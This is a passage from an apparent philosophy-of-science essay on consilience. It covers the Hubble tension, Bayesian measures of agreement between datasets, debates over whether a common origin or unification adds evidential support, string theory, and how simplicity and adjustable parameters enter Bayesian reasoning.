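On this account the calculation of Avogadro's number assumes the kinetic theory, but it isn't circular, because the theory doesn't guarantee that the results will agree. The helium count could have given 10²⁰. Van Fraassen also objects that Perrin modeled molecules as hard elastic spheres, which physicists already had reason to think was false. That is a good reason not to believe in hard spheres, but it matters less for the narrower claim that matter comes in countable units, since the helium calculation assumes nothing about their shape.

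### Two values for the expansion of the universe

The Hubble constant is the rate at which the universe is expanding now. Astronomers give it in kilometres per second per megaparsec, and a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years. If the constant is 70, a galaxy 100 megaparsecs away recedes at about 7,000 kilometres per second.

Measurements of the late universe compare the distances of galaxies with the speeds at which they recede. Most use a distance ladder. Astronomers find the distances of nearby stars by geometry, use those distances to calibrate stars of known brightness, such as pulsating Cepheids, and then use these stars to calibrate supernovae in more distant galaxies.

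Measurements of the early universe start from sound waves that travelled through the hot gas before the universe was about 380,000 years old. These waves left a pattern in the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can see. Physicists calculate how far the waves travelled, a length called the sound horizon, and compare it with the apparent size of the pattern in the sky. They then use the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, to work out today's expansion rate. *The Hubble tension* (Cai and Wang, 2026) reviews the results of both methods.

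| Measurement | Hubble constant |
|---|---|
| Early: microwave background (Planck, ACT and SPT telescopes combined) | 67.19 ± 0.38 |
| Early: galaxy clustering and light elements, without the microwave background | 68.51 ± 0.58 |
| Late: Local Distance Network, combining several methods | 73.50 ± 0.81 |
| Late: Cepheids without supernovae | 73.1 (+2.6, −2.3) |
| Late: red giants and supernovae, Chicago-Carnegie programme | 68.81 ± 2.2 |

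The Local Distance Network's value differs from the microwave background value by 7.1 standard errors and from the galaxy clustering estimate by 5.0. *The Local Distance Network* (2025) allows for the correlations between local methods, which matter because many of them share the same nearby calibrators. Some late measurements use no distance ladder. According to *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026), combining light delays from gravitational lenses with two other such methods gives a value 2.7 standard errors from Planck's.

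Each route is therefore a case of consilience, but the two converge on different numbers. The methods within each route may share a flaw. The early estimates all depend on the calculated sound horizon. Galaxy clustering, for instance, fixes only the product of the sound horizon and the Hubble constant, so a sound horizon about 7% shorter would raise that estimate roughly to the late value. For the late estimates, *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) cautions that astronomers have not reached a consensus on the distance ladder. The Chicago-Carnegie value agrees with the microwave background value and is 2 standard errors below the Network's. *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (2026) recommends setting the rules for selecting data in advance and checking the different kinds of star against each other.

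### Measuring disagreement

Dividing a gap by its standard error is the simplest test of whether two datasets agree. It works well for one quantity with normal errors, but cosmological datasets usually constrain several quantities at once. Marshall, Rajguru and Slosar (2008), in *Bayesian evidence as a tool for comparing datasets*, proposed a ratio called *R* for this case. It divides the probability of all the data, if one set of values describes every dataset, by their probability if each dataset has its own set. With a single quantity and equal errors, *R* is the likelihood ratio derived above. (Their published formula for this case is twice as large, because they make the combined estimate less precise than the separate ones when it should be more precise.)

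They applied *R* to three datasets: the microwave background, supernovae and a galaxy survey. Each pair slightly favoured a single set of values, by a factor of between 1.3 and 5, and the three together did so by a factor of about 90. The joint test is needed because three datasets can agree in pairs without all agreeing, just as three lines can cross in pairs without meeting at one point.

Their prior allowed the Hubble constant to lie anywhere between 40 and 90, a range of 50. The next table gives *R* for the Hubble constant alone, with that range and with a range of 500, which is wide enough to include the earliest estimates. The first row uses values from before the Planck satellite, when the microwave background gave 70.5 ± 1.6 and the distance ladder gave 73.8 ± 2.4.

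| Comparison | Gap in standard errors | *R* with a range of 50 | *R* with a range of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave background and distance ladder, before Planck | 1.1 | 3.6 to 1 for agreement | 36 to 1 for |
| Latest microwave background and Cepheids without supernovae | 2.5 | 2.9 to 1 against | 3.4 to 1 for |
| Latest microwave background and Local Distance Network | 7.1 | 2.8 billion to 1 against | 280 million to 1 against |

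The prior range hardly matters when the gap is 7.1 standard errors, but when the gap is 2.5, the range determines which hypothesis the evidence favors. *Interpreting Internal Consistency of DES Measurements* (2020) warns that changing the prior range can make datasets look consistent when they are not. The figures in the billions are unreliable, because real errors seldom follow a normal distribution as far out as 7.1 standard errors.

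The early agreement was also weaker than it seemed. A ratio of 3.6 to 1 is evidence against unrelated values, but if the rival hypothesis is a hidden error in one of the measurements, with a standard deviation of 3, the data are almost exactly as probable with the error as without it. Cai and Wang recall that this rough agreement did not make anyone suspicious. The discrepancy emerged as the error bars shrank.

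*Consistency of standard cosmologies using Bayesian model comparison and tension quantification* (2026) therefore also uses a statistic called suspiciousness, which does not depend on the prior range. It divides *R* by a factor that reflects how improbable it was, given the prior, that both datasets would pick out the same small region. For two readings of one quantity, *L* cancels and leaves exp(½ − *d*²/4*s*²), so a gap of 5*s* gives about 1 in 300.

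But exact agreement gives a suspiciousness of only 1.65, however precise the measurements are. Removing *L* makes the statistic better at detecting conflict but useless for measuring how impressive an agreement is. Perrin's result was impressive because each method could have given very different numbers, and *L* represents that possibility. Anyone who uses numerical agreement as evidence for a theory therefore has to estimate *L* and defend the estimate.

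### What to do when the numbers conflict

Jacob Stegenga argued in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009) that different methods often give conflicting evidence, and that criteria for agreement offer little guidance when this happens. A statistic such as *R* shows that something is wrong, but not which measurement or assumption is at fault.

Perrin faced this problem in 1908. Albert Einstein had derived a formula for how far molecular impacts should move a suspended grain, but when Victor Henri filmed such grains, their movements did not fit it. Perrin kept the molecular explanation and suspected a mistake in Einstein's derivation. He and his students then measured about 3,000 displacements. The measurements fit the formula, so Perrin's suspicion was wrong, and they gave the same value of Avogadro's number, 7.05 × 10²³, as the height distribution.

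Probability theory does give a rule for dividing the blame. Suppose, for illustration, that before Henri's result Perrin had a credence of 5% that the molecular explanation was false, 20% that the formula was wrong, and 40% that an experiment like Henri's would go wrong. Suppose too that these possibilities are independent, and that a conflict arises exactly when at least one of them is true. The chance of a conflict is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 54%. Learning of the conflict divides each credence by 0.54, so they rise to 9%, 37% and 74%. Because all three rise by the same factor, an error in the experiment remains the most probable of them.

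This answers Stegenga only in part, because the rule needs a credence for each possible failure, and we can rarely get these from agreement between other methods. Cosmologists who disagree about the Hubble constant differ in these credences. Cai and Wang think the measurements have passed enough checks to suggest new physics beyond ΛCDM, while a cosmologist who trusts the distance ladder less will first suspect an error in the ladder.

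A scientist can also correct a discordant value, which carries its own risk. Avogadro's number equals the charge carried by a mole of hydrogen ions divided by the charge of one electron. Robert Millikan had measured the electron's charge by watching charged drops fall through air, which gave 5.9 × 10²³. Perrin doubted Millikan's claimed precision because the result needed a large correction for the drag on very small drops. At Perrin's suggestion, a colleague named Roux repeated the work with tiny sulphur spheres and got 6.9 × 10²³. Roux's experiments suggested that such spheres are smooth, whereas Millikan had treated his drops as rough. Perrin therefore raised Millikan's figure to 6.5 × 10²³ and adopted a mean of 6.7 × 10²³ for the method.

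One strength of Perrin's case, according to Coko, is that nobody adjusted the values to fit one another. But Perrin corrected Millikan's value, which brought it closer to Perrin's own. He had a physical reason for the correction, though it left a nearly right value 11% too high. Millikan had meanwhile raised his own figure by 2%, to about 6.0, which is within 1% of the modern constant.

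## Does a common origin add support of its own?

Perrin believed in molecules, which give the agreement among the thirteen phenomena a common origin. He could instead have accepted his equations, denied that molecules exist, and called the agreement a coincidence. Few scientists today would dispute his choice, but philosophers disagree about what justifies it. Some think a common origin is itself a reason to believe a theory, while others think it only tends to accompany the real reasons.

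### Janssen's common origin inferences

The historian of science Michel Janssen argued in 2002 that scientists have often had strong grounds for a new theory because it traced a striking coincidence to a common origin. Duerr and Wolf (2025), in *Cosmic Conundrums, Common Origins, and Omnivorous Constraints*, reconstruct his "common origin inference" as a rule for inferring that a hypothesis is true when it would explain several otherwise puzzling facts. Janssen's examples include the work of Copernicus and Darwin, plate tectonics, the extinction of the dinosaurs and a puzzle in art history. He thought the main examples had supplied "some of the strongest evidence ever produced by science" about how nature divides into kinds.

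Special relativity, another of his examples, isolates the question well. Hendrik Lorentz believed in an ether at rest. He held that bodies moving through it shrink, and processes in them slow down, by exactly the amounts that hide the motion. His theory needed this to be true of every kind of matter, whatever forces hold it together. In Einstein's 1905 theory, rods and clocks of every material agree because they all measure the same space and time. According to Norton's *Common Origin Inferences and the Material Theory of Induction* (2025), Lorentz accepted that every measurement would come out as Einstein's theory required. The likelihood ratio between the two complete theories is therefore 1. Anyone who prefers Einstein's theory for its common origin must either give it a higher prior or credit it with some support that likelihood ratios leave out.

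Common origin inferences can also go wrong. One of Newton's rules of reasoning was to assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible, and he gave the light of a kitchen fire and of the sun as an example. But the fire shines because of combustion and the sun because of nuclear fusion. Janssen himself mentions Lavoisier, who inferred from the oxygen in acids that oxygen makes them acidic, although hydrochloric acid contains none. Duerr and Wolf object that Janssen's list of successes is short and has no base rate, so it can't show how often such inferences are right.

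Norton concludes that explanation has no evidential force of its own. If the lights go out across a city at the same moment, we infer a power failure, unless we know that the residents had planned to switch off their lights together as a protest. In his view, such background facts determine whether the inference is a good one. He calls Bayesian analysis a "smokescreen of superfluous mathematical formulae", but his example is easy to put in Bayesian terms. Without a planned protest, thousands of households would almost never go dark in the same second by chance, so the darkness strongly favours a power failure. If we knew of a protest, we would expect darkness whether or not the power had failed, so it would no longer favour a power failure. Norton is right, though, that the form of the inference can't supply these probabilities, which we get from what we know about electricity and households.

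### Lange's objections

In Myrvold's account, a common origin adds incremental support only by making facts more informative about one another. The philosopher Marc Lange objected in 2004 that this account sometimes gives credit too easily. According to Castellani and colleagues, he argued that even two unrelated theories joined together would gain support by "unifying" their evidence.

For example, suppose theories *A* and *B* are unrelated and each has a prior credence of 50%. Fact *a* has a probability of 90% if *A* is true and 10% if it is false, and fact *b* depends on *B* in the same way. The stapled hypothesis is that *A* and *B* are both true. If it is true, the two facts are independent, so their mutual information is zero. If it is false, at most one of the theories is true, so learning *a* makes *B*, and therefore *b*, less probable. The mutual information is then about −1.1 bits.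 Myrvold's measure MIU2 subtracts the second value from the first, so it assigns the stapled hypothesis about 1.1 bits of unification.

Schupbach and Myrvold accept that stapled theories gain this support. They reply that this seems wrong only if we assume from the start that unification must explain something to count. The calculation supports their reply. After we learn both facts, the credence in the stapled hypothesis is 81%, the product of the 90% credences in *A* and *B*, so it has gained no more than it should. But the example suggests that "unification" is a misleading name for what MIU2 measures.

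Lange's other objection uses Einstein's 1905 proposal that the energy of light comes in separate packets, or quanta. The proposal explained, among other things, why fluorescent materials usually give off light of a lower frequency than they absorb, and why X-rays knock electrons out of matter. Lange considers a rival hypothesis, that light is not quantised but by coincidence always behaves as if it were. The rival makes the phenomena just as informative about one another, but Lange argues that Einstein took the phenomena to support real quanta more strongly.

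Myrvold answers that it is unclear whether Lange means the support gained or the credence reached. Both hypotheses gain the same incremental support, but the coincidence hypothesis ends with a lower credence because it starts with a very low prior, as did the hypothesis that two coins happened to land alike. Myrvold agrees with Lange if he meant the credence reached, but if he meant the support gained, Bayes' theorem allows no bonus. Myrvold notes that Bas van Fraassen argued in 1989 against any such bonus for explanatory power.

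Someone who wants to keep the bonus could say that people need not reason like ideal Bayesians. The philosopher Peter Lipton made a modest proposal of this kind. He observed that people are often bad at judging likelihoods, so asking which hypothesis would best explain the facts may be a workable substitute for the Bayesian calculation. Myrvold allows that this can be sensible for someone who has to decide quickly, but he thinks we should follow the calculation if the two disagree and the answer matters.

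### One disease or two?

Suppose Jones has pleuritis, an inflammation of the lining of the lungs, and a rash across the cheeks. Lupus can cause both. Jones might instead have flu, which can cause the pleuritis, and Bloom's syndrome, an unrelated inherited disorder that can cause the rash. *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (Blanchard 2018) gives this version of an example from Lange.

Suppose also that each disease produces each symptom it can cause in half of its patients, independently of everything else. Both symptoms then have a probability of 25% if Jones has lupus and 25% if Jones has the other two diseases. Once we assume either diagnosis, one symptom tells us nothing about the other. The evidence therefore does not favour either diagnosis, and neither unifies the symptoms in Myrvold's sense. Myrvold concludes that the choice depends on how common the diseases are, as in these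 two invented populations:

| Lupus | Flu | Bloom's syndrome | Flu and Bloom's syndrome together | Odds on lupus against the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 100 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1 to 10 |

In the first population, lupus is a much better diagnosis, because having one rare disease is more common than having two at once. In the second, a doctor who chose lupus only because it explains both symptoms would usually be wrong.

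### Blanchard's compromise

Blanchard agrees that the two diagnoses differ only in their priors, but he thinks unification is part of why the priors differ. He divides a hypothesis into its explanations of each fact. The hypothesis's prior is the product of the priors of these explanations and a further factor, which is larger the more the explanations support each other. He calls the logarithm of this factor explanatory coherence.

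In the first population, flu and Bloom's syndrome each have a prior of 1%. They do not support each other, so the factor for mutual support is 1 and the prior of the pair is 1% × 1% × 1, or 0.01%. Lupus also has a prior of 1%, which is counted twice because lupus explains both symptoms. The two explanations are the same, so if one is true the other must be, which gives a factor of 100 and a prior of 1% × 1% × 100, or 1%. Blanchard concludes that a unifying hypothesis has the higher prior whenever its separate explanations are as credible as its rival's, and that this requires no special rule in favour of unity.

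This is correct, but it only counts lupus twice and then cancels the second count. Blanchard also shows that the factor does not single out common origins. He compares two hypotheses about the pressures of two gases. One is that both obey Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume at a fixed temperature. The other is that gases merely happen to behave as the law describes. The less credible the shared element, the larger the factor. If we give the law a credence of 50% and the coincidence a credence of 0.1%, their factors are 2 and 1,000. The law still has the higher prior, because the factor only cancels a double count.

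Blanchard therefore concedes that his account cannot justify Lange's claim that a common origin deserves more support than a coincidence that links the facts equally well. He thinks it is worth accepting this limitation to reconcile Bayesian reasoning with inference to the best explanation. Castellani and colleagues say he finds it implausible to treat the two equally, but he accepts equal treatment at the end of his paper.

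Myrvold doubts that any general rule about priors would work. The world contains many patterns without a common origin, and for any pattern someone can invent a hypothesis that links the facts. Even if the rule covered only pairs of hypotheses that link the facts equally well, one through a common origin and the other by stipulation, there might be other evidence against the common origin, as Ptolemy thought there was against a moving earth. According to Myrvold, hypotheses like the as-if quanta deserve low priors, whether or not nature is unified, because they include an improbable coincidence. The only general advice he offers is "Place little prior credence in things you take to be improbable", which he admits is "utterly empty".

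The advice is enough for diseases, where medical records show how rare a combination is, but it is less helpful for choosing between Einstein's and Lorentz's theories. No record shows how often unrelated forces all distort rods and clocks in the same way, so we have to rely on judgment that the coincidence is improbable.

### Reasons to work on a theory

A common origin can also be a reason to work on a theory without yet believing it. Duerr and Wolf would limit Janssen's inference to this use. A hypothesis that would account for many facts offers a large reward if it succeeds, and it often suggests what to investigate next. Norton reports that Janssen now sees common origin inferences mainly as incentives for further exploration. Myrvold complains that the phrase "theory choice" encourages philosophers to confuse deciding to pursue a theory with deciding to believe it.

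The two decisions can differ for a long time. In 1651, more than a century after Copernicus published his system, the astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli listed 49 arguments for the earth's motion and 77 against it. By then, Galileo had already used the system to decide what to look for and which objections to answer.

### When nobody expected a unified theory

Castellani and colleagues think that a common origin can add support after all. They treat the discovery that a unified theory fits the data as evidence, distinct from the facts the theory explains. This discovery is surprising when the data are of very different kinds and scientists do not expect one theory to cover them all, as Whewell stressed when he wrote about unforeseen agreement.

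A theory is viable if it would agree with all the data anyone could collect in the domain. They argue that the best explanation of why such different data allow a unified theory is that the viable theory is unified. They then infer that, if there are few other unified theories, the one the scientists have found is probably the viable one.

The argument works only if "the theory" means whatever theory the scientists develop, so that they can discover whether it is unified. If it meant a particular theory, such as Newton's, being unified would be part of its definition, and the scientists could not discover that it is unified.

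Write *T* for the claim that the viable theory is unified, and *U* for the claim that at least one unified theory fits the data collected so far. *T* implies *U*, so Bayes' theorem gives:

P(*T* | *U*) = P(*T*) / [P(*T*) + P(not-*T*) × P(*U* | not-*T*)]

The discovery multiplies the odds on *T* by 1 / P(*U* | not-*T*). The less likely it was that a unified theory would fit the data if *T* were false, the stronger the evidence. This assumes that we learn only that such a theory exists.

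Their numerical example has ten theories that fit the data, one of them unified. The scientists consider the unified theory twice as likely to be viable as each of the others, so their credence is 2/11 in the unified theory and 1/11 in each of the others. If they do not know whether the theory in hand is the unified one, their credence in it is 0.10. Learning that it is raises this to 2/11, or about 0.18. The increase comes entirely from their prior preference for the unified theory, since they were already certain that one existed.

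Now suppose that a unified theory was not certain to exist, and that there was only a 10% chance of one fitting the data if the viable theory is not unified. The discovery then multiplies the odds on *T* by 10, from 2:9 to 20:9, which is a credence of 0.69. Castellani and colleagues also allow a 10% chance of a second unified theory, which lowers the credence in the one found to 0.66.

The result is sensitive to how surprising the discovery is:

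| Chance that a unified theory would fit even if the viable theory is not unified | Likelihood ratio | Credence that the viable theory is unified |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 18% |
| 50% | 2 | 31% |
| 10% | 10 | 69% |
| 1% | 100 | 96% |

### Which assumptions carry the result?

Castellani and colleagues prove that the effect disappears without a prior preference for unified theories. Suppose ten theories fit the data, there is a 10% chance that one of them is unified, and each of the ten is equally likely to be viable. The credence that the viable theory is unified is then 1%. Discovering a unified theory among the ten raises this to 10%. This makes it more credible that nature is unified in this respect, but the unified theory is no more credible than the others, because each of the ten already had a credence of 10%.

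The preference for unified theories also cannot be strong if it is very surprising that one fits the data. The viable theory can be unified only if some unified theory fits the data, so anyone who doubts that one does must also doubt that the viable theory is unified. A scientist who starts with a credence of 1% in *T*, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a unified theory exists even if *T* is false, reaches only 9% on learning that one exists. Castellani and colleagues concede that a strong enough preference would give the same final credence in their example without any surprise. The scientists would then have to consider the unified theory about 17 times as likely as each of the others, instead of twice.

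It is also doubtful how far this support is separate from Myrvold's. In the coin example, a one-coin theory fits only if the two records match, and with two coins the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. The surprise of finding that a one-coin theory fits therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1,024, the same as the mutual information gave, so counting both would count the same evidence twice. The surprise model does add something when scientists have had the data for years without knowing whether any unified theory fits. An ideal Bayesian would have worked that out at once, but people have to discover it, and the discovery can properly change their credences.

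The second step of the argument needs a reason to think there are few rival unified theories. For this, Castellani and colleagues use the no-alternatives argument, which one of them, the philosopher Richard Dawid (not the statistician Philip Dawid), had helped to develop earlier. If scientists have searched seriously for another unified theory and failed to find one, that is evidence that few exist.

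Suppose the viable theory is unified, there is either one unified theory or ten, with equal probability, and each is equally likely to be the viable one. The credence in the theory already found is then 55%. If a search would have had an 80% chance of finding another theory had there been ten, its failure raises the credence to 85%. But if theories are so hard to construct that the chance was only 20%, the credence rises only to 60%. Failure to find an alternative is therefore weak evidence unless we have some idea of how hard alternatives are to find.

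Finding one unified theory can also show scientists how to build others. If the scientists in the main example ended up with ten equally good unified theories, they would divide the 69% credence among them, giving each 6.9%.

### Surprising and unsurprising unified theories

Castellani and colleagues apply the model to Newton first. They argue that in Newton's day, Kepler's laws were as well confirmed as Newton's theory and linked the same facts, so Newton's advantage came from the surprising existence of one theory behind them all. Newton's theory also gave no method for constructing rivals.

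Castellani and colleagues also consider special relativity in an imaginary history without the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to detect any motion of the earth through the ether. Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism seemed to rest on incompatible principles. No measured value in one explained a value in the other, so there was no mutual information to unify. They think Einstein would still have had strong support, because nobody had reason to expect that one theory could cover both. They may be right, but they cannot say how improbable a unified theory was in either example.

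Castellani and colleagues do give a number for grand unified theories in particle physics. Physicists describe the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces using three symmetry groups, which are sets of transformations that leave the laws unchanged. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow found that the known particles fit the patterns of a single larger group, called SU(5). Castellani and colleagues report estimates that only about 3.2% of the particle lists physicists might plausibly have found would fit in this way. If a physicist began with a credence of 3% in grand unification, learning of this fit would raise it to 49%.

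As they acknowledge, this example doesn't need the concept of unification. Grand unified theories require the particles to fit such a pattern, and the particles do, which gives an ordinary likelihood ratio of about 31. Finding SU(5) also led physicists to other groups that fit equally well, so the fit supports the general idea but only weakly supports any one group. Experiments in the 1980s ruled out the simplest SU(5) theory, because protons did not decay at the rate it predicted.

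Theories of how the Indo-European languages spread illustrate the opposite situation. One theory linked the languages to farmers who spread from Anatolia from about the sixth millennium BC, and another to horse riders from the Eurasian steppe around 3000 BC. Each unified the spread of a language family with the spread of a technology. According to Castellani and colleagues, genetic studies of people and horses have since made both doubtful and suggest a more complicated history. The evidence was so sparse that a careful scholar could probably have constructed some unified account whatever had really happened. The two incompatible accounts should themselves have been a warning of this. Castellani and colleagues make the same point about conspiracy theories, which are so flexible that it is no surprise when one fits the evidence.

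### String theory

Arguments from unification matter most where experiments are out of reach, as in string theory, which treats all particles and forces, including gravity, as vibrations of tiny strings. Rickles (2010), in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*, notes that the theory's distinctive predictions concern scales far beyond any conceivable experiment, and that people usually attribute its credibility to its ability to unify what physicists already knew.

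Part of this unification came as a surprise. Physicists first developed string theory to describe the strong force, which binds atomic nuclei, but it included a massless particle that had no place in such a theory. In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz recognised this as the particle a quantum theory of gravity needs. Tamiaki Yoneya had independently linked string theory to Einstein's theory of gravity a year earlier. Nobody had designed string theory to include gravity, although Scherk and Schwarz had to change the value of one constant, the tension of the strings.

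On the surprise model, this success supports string theory only if a theory uniting gravity with the other forces would have been unlikely to exist otherwise and there are few alternatives. Richard Dawid has used the no-alternatives argument to defend physicists' confidence in the theory. But string theory needs six extra dimensions, curled up too small to see, and they could take a huge number of shapes, with different consequences for the particles we observe. The more freedom physicists have to choose the shape, the less surprising it would be if some version fitted the known particles.

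Rickles thinks that string theorists' confidence rests more on the theory's unexpected success in mathematics. Mathematicians wanted to count the curves of various degrees (roughly, levels of complexity) on a certain six-dimensional space. They knew there were 2,875 of degree one and 609,250 of degree two. Philip Candelas and colleagues used string theory to calculate all the counts at once, and got 317,206,375 for degree three, which turned out to be right. Rickles argues that it would be a kind of miracle if a theory on the wrong track gave such results.

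The physicist Lee Smolin objects that false theories can also produce good mathematics. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin proposed that atoms are knots in the ether, which led Peter Guthrie Tait to classify knots and start a lasting branch of mathematics. Rickles replies that mathematical success counts for less than experimental success, but still gave physicists some reason to believe Kelvin's theory until better evidence arrived.

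Smolin's objection is stronger. The number of curves would be 317,206,375 whether or not nature contains strings. A wrong answer would have exposed a fault in the theory's mathematics, so a right answer supports the physics only by making such a fault less likely. Suppose a physicist is 50% confident that the mathematics is sound and 5% confident that strings exist. If only sound mathematics could produce the right count, the success raises the physicist's confidence in strings to 10%. Further successes of the same kind would not raise it more, because the physicist would already be certain that the mathematics is sound.

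## How does consilience relate to simplicity and other explanatory virtues?

Because string theorists can't test their theory by experiment, they have defended it by pointing to its unity and mathematical success. Philosophers call such features explanatory virtues. People prefer one explanation to another for virtues such as scope, simplicity or unification. Most lists of virtues include consilience or something close to it, but a theory can gain consilience while becoming less simple or fitting less well with other theories.

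### Kuhn's five criteria

Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, chose five characteristics of a good theory:

- accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations;
- consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories;
- scope: its consequences extend far beyond the facts it was designed to explain;
- simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise be isolated;
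- fruitfulness: it leads to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relationships among known ones.

Kuhn does not use Whewell's word "consilience", but the idea overlaps with three of his criteria for theory choice. Scope is close to Whewell's test that a hypothesis should cover facts of a different kind from those it was formed to explain. Simplicity, in Kuhn's sense, is closer to unification than to having few parts. Fruitfulness includes finding new links between known facts.

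Kuhn thought scientists could share all five criteria and still reasonably disagree, because the criteria are imprecise and often conflict. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the accepted physics, which relied on a stationary earth to explain falling stones, water pumps and the slow movement of clouds. Copernicus's system was simpler in only one sense. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus's needed only one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain the general pattern of its motion.

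Norton objects to calling such criteria values or virtues. Two people can hold opposite values without either being mistaken, so the words suggest that criteria for theory choice are "freely chosen", as *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* puts it. The example of Copernicus supports Norton to some extent. Consistency with accepted physics affects the prior credence in a moving earth, and the physics accepted at the time was wrong. Astronomers who gave this consistency great weight were mistaken about a fact, although they had good reasons.

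Writers also cause confusion by using the same word for different virtues, as Zukerman (2024) finds in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, a comparison of sixteen works. For Stathis Psillos, for example, "consilience" means roughly fit with background knowledge. Zukerman also reports Bas van Fraassen's distinction between epistemic virtues, such as consistency and fit with the data, and pragmatic virtues, which give us reasons to use a theory whether or not it is true. Van Fraassen counts scope, simplicity and unification as pragmatic. This seems too sweeping, because unification can be a reason to believe a theory when the data support it. Two matching records of coin tosses favoured one coin over two by 1,024 to 1, which is a reason to believe there was one coin.

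### What an added assumption costs

Thagard's criteria can conflict too. According to Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction*, Thagard recognised that consilience and simplicity "militate against each other", because a theory can often explain more facts if we add assumptions. Thagard's third criterion, analogy, favours explanations that resemble ones we already accept. *The Best Explanation*, the English original of his article, gives the example of the wave theory of light, which borrowed from the explanation of sound. Fresnel's crosswise vibrations, which sound does not have, made the theory more consilient but weakened the analogy.

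Thagard left open how to weigh the criteria against each other, but probability theory can quantify the penalty for an added assumption. Suppose a theory gives an awkward fact a probability of only 1%. An extra assumption would make the fact certain, but the assumption itself has only a 1% probability if the theory is true. Allowing for the assumption hardly helps the theory, because it raises the probability of the fact only from 1% to about 2%. That total is the 1% chance that the assumption is true plus the nearly 1% chance that the fact happened without it.

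Suppose there are three such facts, of different kinds and otherwise unrelated. If each is explained by a separate assumption that has a 1% probability, the probability of all three rises about eightfold, from 1 in a million to 8 in a million. If a single 1% assumption explains all three, the probability rises to 1 in 100, a 10,000-fold increase. This is why Thagard penalised assumptions with narrow uses and gave theories credit for explaining new classes of facts without them. Fresnel's assumption that light vibrates crosswise was worth adding because it also gave the law of double refraction.

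### Splitting a credence into virtues

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that the explanatory virtues are parts of a Bayesian calculation. They take the logarithm of the posterior credence in an explanation *H*, given facts *E*₁ to *E*ₙ, and split it into a sum:

log P(*H* | all the facts) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + theoretical values + context − log P(all the facts)

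The last term is the same for every explanation, so it doesn't affect comparisons. The others are:

- Descriptiveness is log P(*E*₁ | *H*) + … + log P(*E*ₙ | *H*). It measures how well the explanation predicts each fact taken singly.
- Co-explanation is the logarithm of P(all the facts | *H*) divided by the product of the separate probabilities. It measures how much the explanation links the facts, and for two facts it is the mutual information in Myrvold's account.
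- Theoretical values are features that we can assess before seeing the facts, such as simplicity.
- Context covers other background expectations, such as that diseases cause symptoms and not the reverse.

Their "unification" is the co-explanation we should expect, on average, if the explanation is true. We can calculate it before seeing any data, and the co-explanation of the actual data may turn out to be lower. Suppose a disease gives half of its patients a fever and half of them a rash, and 90% have either both symptoms or neither. The hypothesis that a patient has this disease has a unification of 0.53 bits. If the patient turns out to have both symptoms, the co-explanation is 0.85 bits. If the patient has only a fever, it is −2.3 bits, because that combination is rare in this disease.

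Wojtowicz and DeDeo class unification as a theoretical value, which can raise or lower a theory's prior. Probability theory does not require this adjustment. A unifying theory already gains support through co-explanation when the linked facts are observed, so it does not need a higher prior as well. Someone who thinks nature is mostly unified can still give unifying theories a higher prior, but that is a belief about nature and needs its own evidence.

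The split also explains some ordinary reasoning errors as the result of giving one part too much weight. A person who considers only descriptiveness treats related facts as if they were independent, like a reader who counts copies of one news report as separate evidence. A person who overvalues co-explanation tends to overgeneralise, forcing exceptions to fit a rule.

### Why adjustable parts lose support

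Simplicity can enter the Bayesian calculation in two places. We may give a simpler theory a higher prior. A theory with fewer adjustable parameters may also make the data more probable, because it spreads its probability over fewer possible results.

For example, suppose a rigid theory has only one constant, which measurements of one class of facts have fixed. The theory then implies that a quantity in a second class of facts equals 7. A tunable theory explains the first class just as well but has another constant, which can give the quantity any whole value from 1 to 20. Before measuring the quantity, we have no reason to prefer any of these values. The instrument that measures it reads correctly 80% of the time, one unit too high 10% of the time, and one unit too low the other 10%.

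| Reading | Probability on the rigid theory | On the tunable theory, at its best setting | On the tunable theory, averaged over settings | Likelihood ratio for the rigid theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 80% | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| 8 | 10% | 80% | 5% | 2 |
| 10 | 0% | 80% | 5% | 0 |

The tunable theory can always match the reading, so it never looks worse than the rigid theory if we judge it by its best setting. But we would choose that setting only after seeing the reading. Averaged over its settings, the tunable theory gives every reading in the table a probability of 5%. A reading of 8 therefore favours the rigid theory by 2 to 1, even though the rigid theory implies 7. If two more classes of facts each required another such constant in the tunable theory, and the rigid theory got both exactly right as well as the 7, the likelihood ratio in favour of the rigid theory would be 16³, or 4,096.

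The average depends on which settings of the adjustable part were plausible. If we had reason to expect a setting of 6, 7 or 8, the tunable theory would give the reading of 7 a probability of 33%, and the ratio would fall from 16 to 2.4. The number of adjustable constants is therefore only a rough guide to how much support a theory loses.

If we also consider the rigid theory twice as credible to begin with, a reading of 7 gives odds of 32 to 1 in its favor. This prior preference is the same for every reading, but the likelihood ratio can count against the simpler theory, as it does for a reading of 10.

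The same simplicity is easy to count twice. Wojtowicz and DeDeo treat penalties for adjustable parameters, such as the one in the Bayesian information criterion, as part of the prior. But the statistician Gideon Schwarz derived that criterion as an approximation to the likelihood averaged over the parameters' possible values, so anyone who has already done that averaging should not subtract the penalty as well.

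Another problem with counting assumptions, as Scorzato (2025) explains in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, is that we can always invent a symbol Ξ that stands for all of a theory's assumptions together and write the whole theory as Ξ = 0, which leaves it with one assumption. Scorzato's remedy is to count only in formulations whose basic quantities we can measure directly, with an ordinary value and margin of error, which we can't generally do for Ξ. Rewriting a theory as Ξ = 0 also leaves its averaged likelihood unchanged, because renaming the constants doesn't change the probability of any reading.

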